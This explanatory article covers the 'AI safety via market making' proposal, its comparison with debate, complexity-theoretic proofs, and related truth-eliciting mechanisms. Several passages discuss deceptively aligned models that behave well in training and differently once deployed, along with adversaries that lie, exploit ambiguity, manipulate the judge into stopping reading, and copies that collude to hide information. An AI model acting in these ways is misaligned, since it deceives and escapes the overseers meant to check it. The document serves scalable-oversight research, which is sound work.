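# Market making between AI systems as a way to get truthful answers from superhuman models

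## How the market-making procedure works and how it differs from debate

AI safety via market making is a method for training AI systems to give truthful answers to questions that their human supervisors could not answer alone. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed it in the 2020 post *AI safety via market making*. Training uses two models. The market maker predicts what a human judge will finally believe about a question, and the adversary is rewarded for arguments that change this prediction. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose answers the supervisors cannot reliably check.

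Training a model on human ratings rewards answers that look right to the raters. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. The same reward can work tolerably well for a model that knows no more than its raters but fail for one that knows far more. They also describe an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip shown to evaluators.

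Hubinger built on an earlier response to this problem, called debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, which stands in for all the others because a strong debater would have chosen a different line if it led to a win. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical matter. After training, the opening answer can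 be used without running the debate.

### The training loop

The simplest version of market making handles yes-or-no questions. For a question Q₀, the training in Hubinger's post goes as follows.

1. The market maker, M, reads the question and outputs a price p₀, its probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. The adversary, Adv, reads the question and writes an argument x₀ meant to shift that price as far as possible. It can query the market maker on any question, not only on this one.
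3. The argument joins the question in a longer transcript, Q₁, and the market maker gives a new price p₁ on the basis of that transcript.
4. The loop repeats until the price stops moving or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.
5. The judge, H, reads all the arguments and gives a final probability of yes, written p∗.

After training, the developer deploys the market maker and discards the adversary. A user who asks a question gets a price immediately, without any arguments. Hubinger expects the adversary to be of little use by itself, because the market maker keeps learning what the adversary has found, which keeps changing the adversary's target.

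Each model has its own loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For the market maker at step t it is

market maker's loss = −p∗ log(pₜ) − (1 − p∗) log(1 − pₜ)

This is the cross-entropy between the price and the judge's final estimate, a standard measure of how badly a forecast fits an outcome. It is smallest when pₜ equals p∗. Every price in the sequence faces the same p∗, including the first, which the market maker gives before it has seen any argument. For the adversary the loss is

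adversary's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

or minus the size of the price shift that its argument causes. The direction of the shift makes no difference. At the last step, where no further price exists, the judge's p∗ can take its place, or the market maker can run once more. The two losses do not sum to zero, so one model's gain need not be the other's loss, as it is between two debaters.

Suppose the judge starts at 0.5. A misleading claim moves the judge to 0.9, and a rebuttal then brings the judge back to 0.6, where no further argument has any effect. An untrained market maker might simply track the judge's current opinion:

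| Transcript | Price | Market maker's loss | Shift caused by the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.4 |
| Question and misleading claim | 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.3 |
| Question, claim and rebuttal | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 |

The final estimate is 0.6, so the market maker does worst at the moment when it follows the misleading claim. Over many such questions, training pushes it towards a price of 0.6 from the start, and towards staying at 0.6 when the misleading claim arrives, because a rebuttal usually follows. The adversary's claim then shifts nothing and earns nothing. (Critics doubt that training would settle at this point, since an adversary with no reward left has a reason to vary its arguments.)

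Neither formula includes the correct answer to the question, so a price of 0.6 gets the best available score even if the true answer is no. The result also depends on the adversary finding the rebuttal. If the adversary had never found it, the judge would have finished at 0.9, and training would have taught the market maker to predict 0.9. The market maker's loss would have been lower, at 0.325, because a confident judge is easier to predict, whether or not the confidence is warranted.

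### The market analogy

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 depending on whether an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs p dollars and a "no" share costs 1 − p, and a trader with a small budget B can take an action that changes the event's probability to q. If q is above p, the trader buys B/p yes shares and expects a return of qB/p. If q is below p, the trader buys no shares instead and expects a return of (1 − q)B/(1 − p). In both cases, the expected return grows as the action moves the probability further from p.

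If some action could move the probability in such a market a long way, a trader would profit by taking it. A stable price therefore approximates the probability after all such actions, including those nobody has taken yet. Hubinger applies this to a market on whether the judge will end up answering yes, where the actions are arguments. The stable price then estimates the judge's reflective equilibrium, which is the view a person would hold after hearing all relevant arguments and that no further argument would change.

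The analogy is imperfect. Training runs for a limited number of rounds, so a price can look stable only because the procedure stopped early. Also, a move that is more profitable for a trader does not always earn the adversary more reward. In the example above, a trader who caused the move from 0.5 to 0.9 would expect 1.8 times the budget back, while one who caused the move from 0.9 to 0.6 would expect 4 times the budget. The adversary, however, gets more reward for the first move. The post acknowledges that the trader's return has a different slope on each side of the price.

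### Buying truth from a liar, and the need for myopia

While working on the proposal, Hubinger noticed that it resembled an earlier one by the researcher Katja Grace. Her *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an expert with plenty of evidence. The buyer can verify that any piece of evidence is real but does not trust the expert to show all of it, and the expert could probably make a case for either side by choosing what to show. Grace's solution is to pay the expert each time the buyer's mind changes within a fixed period. An expert who stopped while the buyer held the wrong conclusion would give up a payment, since the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more. The buyer could cheat by refusing to admit to a change of mind, so Grace suggests tying the buyer's stated belief to a commitment, such as an action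 the buyer must take or a bet the buyer must honour if the period ends with that belief.

Like Grace's proposal, market making rewards changing minds, but it drops the safeguard of checkable evidence. Grace's expert can mislead only by choosing which evidence to present, while Hubinger's adversary can write any text, including falsehoods.

*Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020), a post that dates from 2014 by a co-author of the debate paper, describes a way of betting on a judge's opinion. Alice and Bob bet on what a third person, Judy, will conclude about their disagreement. Judy raises the stakes until Alice and Bob accept nearly the same odds or she can take both bets at a guaranteed profit. In the first case, she can use their odds and skip the argument. In the second, the profit pays for the time it takes to hear them out. Alice and Bob can bet on intermediate claims in the same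 way, which lets Judy rely on odds for claims that would take too long to examine. As with the price in market making, the bets concern what Judy will believe, so the facts affect them only by influencing her.

By Hubinger's account, Christiano also considered Grace's scheme and concluded that it was untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would break the information into arbitrarily small pieces to collect the most money. The adversary's loss has the same problem. Suppose there are ten findings in favour of yes and ten in favour of no, each of which doubles or halves the judge's odds, and the market maker still tracks the judge's current opinion. If the adversary presents all ten yes findings together and then all ten no findings, the price moves from 0.5 to 0.999 and back, for a total shift of just under 1. If it alternates between yes and no findings, one at a time, the price moves between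 0.5 and 0.667 twenty times, for a total shift of 3.33. Alternating also takes twenty rounds to present what could be presented in two, and if the rounds run out first, the judge decides on only part of the evidence.

Hubinger therefore requires both models to have per-step myopia, meaning that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. A myopic adversary gains nothing by holding a finding back, so it immediately releases everything that pushes the price in its chosen direction. Hubinger calls the requirement "more of a feature than a bug", arguing that nearly every other training approach also needs some form of myopia. Whether training can reliably produce such a model is disputed.

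### Open-ended questions, cross-examination and oversight

A system that only answers yes or no, and gives no reasons, has limited uses, all the more so because it will sometimes be wrong. In the general version the market maker outputs a probability distribution over all the texts that the judge might write as a final answer, which a language model can do word by word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer, A:

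market maker's loss = −log M(Qₜ)|A

The adversary's loss becomes −KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ)). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution predicts another, so the adversary does best when the market maker's earlier forecast poorly predicts its later one. After training, the market maker can generate samples of what the judge would say after hearing the arguments.

To deal with an adversary that lies, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from debate. Barnes and colleagues introduced it after dishonest debaters repeatedly used ambiguity to avoid defeat, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument. A debater might assert that there are five primes up to 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It can then list 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the first range and 5 and 7 when challenged on the second, counting 5 twice. Cross-examination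 lets the opponent question several copies of the debater, frozen at the moment when it made the claim and unable to communicate with each other. The dishonest debater must then either fix every detail in advance, which leaves the flaw open to attack, or risk having its copies contradict one another in front of the judge.

In market making, each argument comes with a frozen copy of the adversary that produced it, which can be questioned and have its internal workings inspected. If the adversary lies at one step and the market maker's prediction jumps, the adversary can question the copy at the next step, find a contradiction and report it. The judge then disregards the lie, the prediction moves back, and the adversary's reward for exposing the lie is the size of that move. With enough training, the market maker should learn that lies are exposed by the end, and stop changing its prediction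 when one appears. Hubinger says that this discourages only the lies that get caught, and hopes that all of them will be.

Cross-examination does not prevent deceptive alignment in the market maker, which is the model people will use. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that developers deploy it, and then behaves differently. This strategy requires looking beyond the current step, so a myopic model should have no use for it. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to the market maker's loss. The judge, with the market maker's help, estimates the probability that the market maker's output is non-myopic, and training penalises the model in proportion. The adversary's loss gets a corresponding term. This is circular because the judge relies on the model under examination. Hubinger hopes the check will become more accurate as the market maker improves, provided that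 many of the training questions are relevant to oversight. Pure prediction does not guarantee myopia, because a forecast can influence the outcome it describes. A market maker could score well by publishing prices that lead the judge to agree with them.

### Hubinger's case against debate

Hubinger claims two main advantages over debate. The first is that market making takes more arguments into account. When a question has many possible answers, two debaters show the judge only the best case for the two most convincing positions. In market making, a stable price has to withstand every argument the adversary could produce for any position, which should bring it closer to the judge's reflective equilibrium. This advantage is greatest over the simplest form of debate, and Irving and colleagues also consider versions with more than two agents. It should also be smaller on yes-or-no questions,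 which have only two positions.

The other advantage, which Hubinger considers the most significant for keeping the models from becoming deceptive, is that an overseer may have less to verify. A debater has to plan several turns ahead to win, but it must not plan beyond the current debate, or it could behave well now to gain something later. An overseer would therefore have to work out how far ahead the debater plans. In market making, neither model needs to plan beyond one step, so the overseer only has to detect whether either model plans further ahead at all. Hubinger suspects that this is considerably easier, but the post offers no working test for it. Developers could also add an independent overseer to debate, so having one does not by itself distinguish the two schemes. Market making also requires two different models to be safe rather than one.

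The post presents no experiments and calls for some. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later tried a form of market making with language models.

Hubinger concedes that market making, like debate, may fail to lead the judge to the truth. Some false arguments may persuade people more than any true one, even after people have heard every possible counterargument, and the price would then settle on the false answer. In a reply to a comment on the post, Hubinger said that market making's equilibrium was probably better than debate's, but did not believe this very strongly, and described the main attraction as reaching a similar result in a way more compatible with myopia.

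## Arguments and proofs about what the procedure rewards

### How hard a question can the procedure answer?

The first commenter on *AI safety via market making* objected to Hubinger's claim that market making takes more arguments into account than debate, arguing that debate can settle much harder questions for the same amount of reading by the judge. A judge in debate only has to pick the better of two arguments, while a judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments given, with no reason to trust their source.

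The commenter's example is a sum of N numbers, where the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 add up to 31. A dishonest debater who claims 33 must also say what each half of the list adds up to, perhaps 9 and 24. The opponent accepts the 9 and disputes the 24. The dishonest debater splits the 24 into 14 and 10, and the opponent disputes the 10. The judge then adds 2 and 6, gets 8, and rejects the total. Eight numbers take three splits and 1,024 numbers take ten, because the number of splits grows with the logarithm of N. In market making, a claim about half the list is no use to a judge who cannot check it, so the adversary has to go through every addition, or 1,023 additions for 1,024 numbers.

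Complexity theory provides a general way to make such comparisons, by sorting problems into classes according to how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input, n. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge in debate as a polynomial-time algorithm and worked out which problems the debaters could help it solve. On this model, the commenter placed debate at PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The commenter placed market making at NP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check.

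Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own answers to smaller questions. For example, if the question is the sum of a list of numbers, the judge might listen to only two kinds of argument. If the list contains one number, the adversary may point to that number. If the list is longer, the adversary may report the market maker's most probable answers for the two halves and add them.

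The proof is by induction. If the market maker gives a wrong answer for a one-number list, the adversary can shift the prediction by pointing to the number. If the market maker is right about every list shorter than n, its answers for the two halves of a list of length n are correct, and the judge can add them. The adversary's only available argument leads to this correct total, so the adversary can shift the prediction whenever the market maker gives a different one. For example, if the market maker gave 33 for the eight numbers above but 9 and 22 for the halves, the adversary would point out that 9 + 22 = 31. A market maker whose predictions the adversary cannot shift therefore gives the correct sum immediately for a list of any length.

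*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends this argument from sums to computation in general. A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. The judge can consult the model, and the time the model takes to answer does not count toward the judge's limit.

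The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in place of a list of numbers. The judge checks one of the machine's steps and accepts the market maker's prediction for the rest. The induction starts from the last step, which the judge can check directly, and works backwards. The machine's memory may be too long for the judge to read, so one version of the proof allows pointers, which are short references to longer texts that can contain further pointers. Without pointers, the judge asks about the machine's state at a numbered step or the symbol at a numbered position. The judge can handle these numbers because even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

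| Class | Problems it contains | Schemes with a proof that they reach it |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making without pointers; amplification |
| NEXP | A yes answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Market making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

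Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Amplification is another approach to scalable oversight, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that same model. Hubinger had at first proved only that amplification without pointers reaches PSPACE, which left market making as the only approach at EXP. A commenter then sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP, and Hubinger agreed.

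The results in the table are all lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to do more. Hubinger tried the same induction on debate, but it failed because debate gives guarantees only for trees of argument that the judge can evaluate. The proofs also depend on optimal play. If the judge could rely only on what a polynomial-time algorithm can verify, debate would reach NP.

#### Circular support

In the sum example, every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, until the judge reaches single numbers. The first commenter objected that arguments need not shrink like this. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Both statements are false, but each follows from the other. These equations stand in for much longer ones, where the judge can check the algebra linking two claims but can't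 check either claim directly. A market maker that gave both wrong answers would predict such a judge perfectly, so its loss would be as low as if it had given the right ones.

Hubinger answered that, for any question a computer can answer, the judge could at least in theory insist on arguments that always lead to smaller claims, and that training could also include some of the smaller questions directly. The commenter accepted this in theory but thought no real judge would manage it, and compared it to saying that a person could in theory write down a perfect reward. Another participant suggested that judges would naturally find a forward calculation more convincing than a roundabout one. For example, if the last number in a list is 12 and the market maker puts the sum of the others at 143, the judge can easily accept a total of 155. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long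 ones during training. The same participant conceded that this is less natural outside computation, where it may be unclear which of two questions is simpler.

The first commenter also acknowledged that circularity might not matter much in practice. A true claim usually has many independent arguments for it, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Unlike market making, debate has some protection against circularity. The debaters show the judge a whole path of argument, so an opponent can point out a circle in it, unless the circle is longer than the debate.

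#### Whether the theorem fits the problem

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, thinks R is unlikely to be the right result for market making. One concern is whether such theorems relativise, meaning they still hold when everyone involved can consult a black box whose workings nobody can examine. This matters because human judgement is closer to a black box than to an algorithm written out in full. A well-known theorem holds that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any correct answer in PSPACE, but it fails when the parties can consult a typical black box. Irving therefore considers the theorem uninformative about oversight. He suspects there are more obstacles of this sort but has no formal model of them. The proof for market making also doesn't account for the practical limit on how much human data is available. A later post, *The need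 to relativise in debate* (2025), discusses the relativisation requirement.

Irving does not object to pointers as such. His comment on protocols that use them notes that the provers may have to do unlimited work in preparation, while the verifier's work stays within a fixed polynomial of the input length. When two provers compete, a malicious one cannot force an honest one to do much more work than an honest exchange would take. This setup is closer to debate than to market making.

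#### Real models are not optimal

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that the proofs describe optimal models that developers cannot build. An optimal model under these schemes would solve problems far beyond polynomial time, which no physical machine can do in practice, so safety arguments about the optimal model do not establish that a real one is safe. This objection assumes that PSPACE contains problems outside polynomial time. Hubinger described the proofs as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory. Another participant thought the right response was to look for guarantees that also hold for models that are not optimal.

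Small errors are a particular problem for the induction. The answer for a list of 1,024 numbers depends, through repeated halving, on 2,046 answers about shorter lists. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, all of them would be right only about 13% of the time. The judge could then reach a wrong total from the cited halves, and training would penalise the correct one. Hubinger replied to a similar comment that the result concerns the limit of training on arbitrarily large amounts of data.

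The judge in the proofs also differs from a person, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, while people have fixed limits. One commenter noted that a person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class thought to be intractable but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication takes only polynomial time. The same commenter found the original proof for debate more persuasive as an analogy. That proof works by narrowing a disagreement to a point the judge can check, which is also how debate should encourage honesty in practice, whereas few people expect real models to answer questions by simulating Turing machines.

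### Does training settle?

The proofs identify the answer an optimal market maker would give, but they don't show whether training would reach it. Once the market maker predicts the judge perfectly, the adversary earns nothing, so it has a reason to try something else. Suppose the question is what 100 numbers add up to, and the total is about 1,000. The adversary could pick two of the largest numbers, 20 and 30, claim that it sampled them at random, and estimate the total at 2,500. It gains if this moves the judge even slightly. If, for every answer, the adversary had an argument that led the judge to a different one, training would have no stable answer to settle on. At best, the models would settle into a random mixture of behaviours, and the market maker would be right only some of the time.

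Hubinger replied that a misleading argument loses its value if another argument can undo it. The first commenter answered that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit into the transcript. In the commenter's example, the models can see how N coins landed, but the judge can look at only one coin at a time. When asked how many landed heads, the judge counts the heads seen so far and adds half the number of unseen coins.

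Suppose 530 of 1,000 coins show heads, and an adversary reveals one coin in each of ten rounds. The judge's initial estimate of the number of heads is 500. Each revealed coin moves the estimate by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails, so the final estimate must lie between 495 and 505. The market maker knows that the true number is 530, but it minimizes its loss by predicting about 500. An adversary that reveals coins at random also keeps earning close to 0.5 a round, because the market maker cannot predict which coin will come next.

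Hubinger pointed out that the adversary does not need to fit every argument into the transcript, because it can cite the market maker's answer on whether a particular argument should convince the judge. The commenter agreed that this would solve the problem if the judge could trust those answers and training did not break down, but was unsure whether those conditions would hold.

#### The dispute over myopia

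The commenter expected trouble even with enough rounds to reveal everything. Suppose the question is whether a coin landed heads, which it did, and the adversary has one round in which it can either show the coin to the judge or stay silent. If the adversary always shows it, the judge always ends at a probability of 1, the market maker predicts 1 from the start, and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary shows it half the time, the judge ends at either 1 or 0.5. The market maker's best opening prediction is then 0.75, and the adversary earns 0.25 whether or not it shows the coin. The adversary therefore earns more by being unpredictable, which makes the market maker less accurate.

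Hubinger objected that an adversary reasoning like this is not myopic in the intended sense, because it chooses a policy for its effect on what the market maker has already learned. A myopic adversary should take the market maker as fixed and choose the best action for the current step. Hubinger compared this to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. He regarded the adversary's reasoning about policies as dangerous in itself, because a model capable of it could still become deceptive.

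Even with the market maker taken as fixed, the equilibrium price in the one-coin case is not fully accurate. If the opening price is 1, the adversary earns nothing by showing the coin and 0.5 by staying silent, since silence leaves the judge at 0.5. The market maker then has to lower its price, and the two models reach an equilibrium only at 0.75. More rounds reduce the error, because the adversary may later show a coin it holds back now. The equilibrium price rises to 0.875 with two rounds and to more than 0.999 with ten. The error matters most when rounds are scarce, as they are with 1,000 coins.

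The commenter also asked Hubinger how anyone would train such an adversary. Hubinger suggested starting with a method such as policy gradients, which makes actions more likely when they have earned more reward. Applied one step at a time, this method creates no incentive against myopia, though it does not guarantee myopia either. Hubinger would therefore add the oversight term and cross-examination, while acknowledging that nobody knows whether they would work.

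The commenter guessed that training on the coin problem would not lead the market maker to report the truth, even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. Part of the difficulty is that the adversary has no well-defined problem to solve. Its arguments affect the situations it will face later, but its reward does not account for this effect, so the procedure is neither an ordinary planning problem nor an ordinary two-player game. By contrast, the commenter thought it possible to prove that two debaters trained against each other converge to an equilibrium, because debate is zero-sum.

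Debate needs more than a zero-sum game to be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how to argue that a debate-trained system is acceptable for limited use inside a company, also requires guarantees about exploration. Without them, debaters could leave some options untried, and training could not reward or punish those options. The argument also assumes that a few mistakes would do little harm and that the system is not extremely superhuman.

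### Is a settled answer true?

Hubinger concedes that even if training converges, the price may reflect a false argument that survives every rebuttal. More rounds would not help, because the judge has already heard the rebuttals. The induction proofs rule this out by assuming a judge who ignores everything outside a short list of valid argument forms. Cross-examination should work better against a lie that leads to contradictions than against an error the judge finds natural.

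Irving makes a related point about debate and amplification, which can be seen as ways to approximate a computation too large to carry out in full. For such a method to be safe, the full computation has to remain safe when slightly disturbed, and training has to produce something close to it. Irving warns that systematic human bias can break the first condition regardless of how training goes. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error. Irving gives the example of optimism about new safety schemes, a bias that matters because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to supervise automated safety research.

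The price can also stop moving because the judge has stopped reading arguments. One commenter imagined a first argument that drives the judge's estimate as far as possible from the current price and persuades the judge to read nothing further. All later prices would then equal the judge's final estimate, and the procedure would appear to have converged. Once the market maker had learned to predict such an argument, it would give the manipulated answer from the start. If the adversary could push the judge all the way to either yes or no, the market maker's safest price would be 0.5, which gives a user no information. The commenter later added that debate seems to have the same weakness.

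#### Questions that take too long

Another commenter asked what would happen if a question took the judge far longer to resolve than anything in training. The commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. More than three centuries later, people are still far from a settled view. For example, they do not fully understand when it is rational to vote, or what stops bad ideas from spreading wildly where speech is free.

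If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the market maker learns to predict what the judge thinks at that point. On a question like this one, the judge's view could depend mostly on their background and psychology. A fixed stopping point would do less harm if the judge kept their probability close to 0.5 until the arguments were exhausted, but the commenter doubted that most people could.

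Hubinger intends training to continue until the price stops moving. Developers would have to leave out questions that take too long, and the market maker would have to extend what it learned from quick questions to slow ones. Its training data would not determine how it does this. Suppose every training question settles within 50 rounds. A model that predicts the judge's view after 100 rounds would have the same loss as one that predicts the judge's final view, and the two would differ only on questions that need more than 100 rounds. Hubinger would count the 100-round model as a failure of training to produce the intended goal, but admits that the line between this and a badly chosen goal is blurred.

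When asked what a real model would do, Hubinger said that it depends on unknown facts about neural networks, but guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. Hubinger's next guess was a model that is not deceptive but pursues some odd substitute for the intended goal. On this account, market making offers a good target for training and may make that target easier to reach, but it does not solve the problem of how models generalise.

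The commenter was thinking of urgent decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed AI-based system of government or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger preferred to put off irreversible choices as long as possible, but conceded that this might not be realistic.

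## Theorems about related mechanisms

Researchers have also proved results about incentives in related mechanisms for getting honest information from people or models who know more than whoever rewards them. Like the proofs for market making, these results describe behaviour at equilibrium and do not show that training reaches equilibrium.

### Paying for improvement instead of movement

Hubinger's adversary earns a reward for shifting the price in either direction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, reward a contribution only for improving the judge's decision. They call this the marginal value mechanism and say it generalises market making from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions.

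Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, take turns giving the judge a piece of information. After each turn, the developer notes which decision the judge would make at that point. The exchange ends when the next copy expects to earn more by staying silent than by adding anything. The judge then uses everything the copies have revealed to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision:

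reward for contribution n = E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | everything revealed] − cost of contribution n

Here xₙ is the judge's decision after the nth contribution, U measures how well a decision turns out, and E is the judge's expectation at the end of the exchange.

Suppose the judge has to state the probability of an event and starts at 0.1. The model knows a true but misleading fact, which on its own moves the judge to 0.4. It also knows some context, which brings the judge to 0.2. If U is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual outcome, and information costs nothing, the rewards are:

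| What the model reveals | Judge's estimate | Reward based on the judge's immediate view | Reward based on the judge's view at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fact alone | 0.1 → 0.4 | +0.311 | −0.047 |
| Both facts together | 0.1 → 0.2 | +0.044 | +0.044 |
| Context, after the misleading fact | 0.4 → 0.2 | +0.092 | +0.092 |

If the judge's immediate reaction sets the reward, stating the misleading fact alone brings seven times the reward of stating it with the context, so the model omits the context. Under the marginal value mechanism, a copy that states the misleading fact gets a negative reward once another copy supplies the context, and the copy that supplies it gets a positive reward.

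If the market maker were untrained and only tracked the judge's opinion, Hubinger's adversary would earn 0.3 for the misleading fact and another 0.2 for correcting it, but only 0.1 for presenting both facts together. The marginal value mechanism penalises the misleading fact directly, without having to train a market maker to account for the correction. The two schemes are still closely related. In this example, the marginal value mechanism's reward for a contribution equals the amount by which the contribution lowers the market maker's loss in Hubinger's formula, with the judge's opinions in place of prices.

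The rewards for the misleading fact and the later correction add up, apart from rounding, to the reward for revealing both facts at once. This holds in general because every intermediate decision cancels out of the sum. A liar therefore cannot raise the total by releasing information in small pieces, the problem Christiano raised with Grace's scheme.

Hiding information can still be rewarded if nobody reveals it later. If copies of the same model cooperated, they would reveal only the misleading fact and share a reward of 0.311. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore do not fix the number of turns, so another copy can always earn a reward by making a correction. This should prevent collusion, but it relies on the copies being willing to undercut each other.

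The example also assumes that the judge infers nothing from a model's silence. With the paper's numbers, the missing context could instead have raised the probability to 0.5, and a model seeking an immediate reaction would then have revealed it. A judge who knew that the model had the context could therefore infer from its silence that the context was unfavourable. More generally, the framework assumes that the judge shares a prior with the models and updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. It doesn't include outright lies, only statements whose reliability the judge already knows how to weigh.

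#### What the equilibrium guarantees

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the mechanism's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy makes its best choice at every point the exchange could reach, given how later copies would respond. The first copy makes a contribution that no later copy can profitably add to, because another copy would successfully answer any addition that looked like an improvement. The later copies therefore all stay silent. If several contributions qualify, the first copy picks the one the judge values most on hearing it. In the example, it reveals both facts at once.

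This falls short of the paper's goal, which is for the model to reveal the information that the judge would value most if the judge knew everything the model knows. In the paper's counterexample, a judge has to choose between A and B and starts out believing that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, when the true values are the reverse. One cheap piece of information shows that B is better, a second cheap one appears to refute it, and a third answers the refutation but costs 100.

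It would be best to reveal only the first piece. But a copy that revealed it would lose to the cheap refutation, and no copy would spend 100 to defend a decision worth 1. So the information stays hidden and the judge chooses A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right answer. That guarantee would be weak here, since the loss is 1 and the limit would be about 100.

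### Scoring participants against each other

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs no judge, for questions whose answers nobody can check. Forecasters arrive one at a time, each with some private information, and state a probability after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much better their forecast predicted the final one than the previous forecast did. It measures this with the same cross-entropy used for the market maker's loss.

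The gap of k forecasters stops people from manipulating the market. Suppose a forecaster privately believes 0.49 but could report 0.99 and be believed, and the next forecaster knows almost nothing. If the market scored the first forecast directly against the second, an honest 0.49 would score about −0.69, while a false 0.99 would pull the next forecast up to about 0.99 and score about −0.06. A market maker whose prices influence the judge could gain from a false price in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium when k is large enough, because the private information of k further forecasters outweighs any one person's influence.

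The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, share a prior, and have pieces of information that are independent given the true answer. Each piece must also be informative to some minimum degree without settling the question. Market making lacks this independent information because every argument comes from the same adversary. Filling the market with copies of one model would not provide it either, since the copies would probably share many of the same mistakes.

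Besides honest forecasting, everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by departing from it. The market discourages this by paying nothing for repeating the number, except to the first forecaster and those who receive the flat fee.

#### Peer prediction with language models

The self-resolving market is a form of peer prediction, a family of mechanisms that reward an answer for how well it helps to predict other participants' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply another form to language models. Several models answer the same question. A further model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one of these answers is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that wrote the helpful answer earns

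reward = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the reward is about −0.69. Nobody argues or decides which answer is right, so there is no judge for a persuasive but false argument to mislead.

The first theorem extends a known result from three participants to any number. If all the models and experts share a prior about how participants will answer, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. Models trained on different data would not share a prior, so the second theorem instead requires large pools of participants and experts whose priors come from the same population and do not differ too widely. With high probability, no participant can then gain more than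 a small amount, ε, by answering dishonestly.

The pools may have to be very large. If the two constants that limit the variation within and between priors add up to 2, and the developer wants ε to be 0.1 with 95% probability, the theorem's formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts for a four-option question. For free text of up to about a thousand characters, it gives about 1.6 million of each, because there are far more possible answers. These sizes are sufficient for the proof, but smaller pools might work in practice.

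Neither theorem covers collusion, because both consider one participant becoming dishonest while the rest remain honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that colluding groups are a harder problem. Honesty here means reporting one's own answer, so if every model has the same misconception, honest models will repeat it and help the expert to predict it.

### Paying for evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, pay traders for their reasons as well as their forecasts. Traders can submit a probability, some evidence, or both. When the market settles, a trader receives

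payment = βₜ log qₜ − βₜ₋₁ log qₜ₋₁

where qₜ is the probability that the trader gave to the actual outcome and qₜ₋₁ is the previous trader's. The multiplier β falls as good evidence accumulates. Because the logarithm of a probability is negative, a trader who lowers the multiplier earns money even without changing the forecast. For example, a trader who leaves the forecast at 0.5 and submits evidence that lowers β from 10 to 9 earns 0.69. At a forecast of 0.99, the same contribution would earn only about 0.06 on average. The market thus pays most for evidence when it is most uncertain, and it doesn't matter which side the evidence supports.

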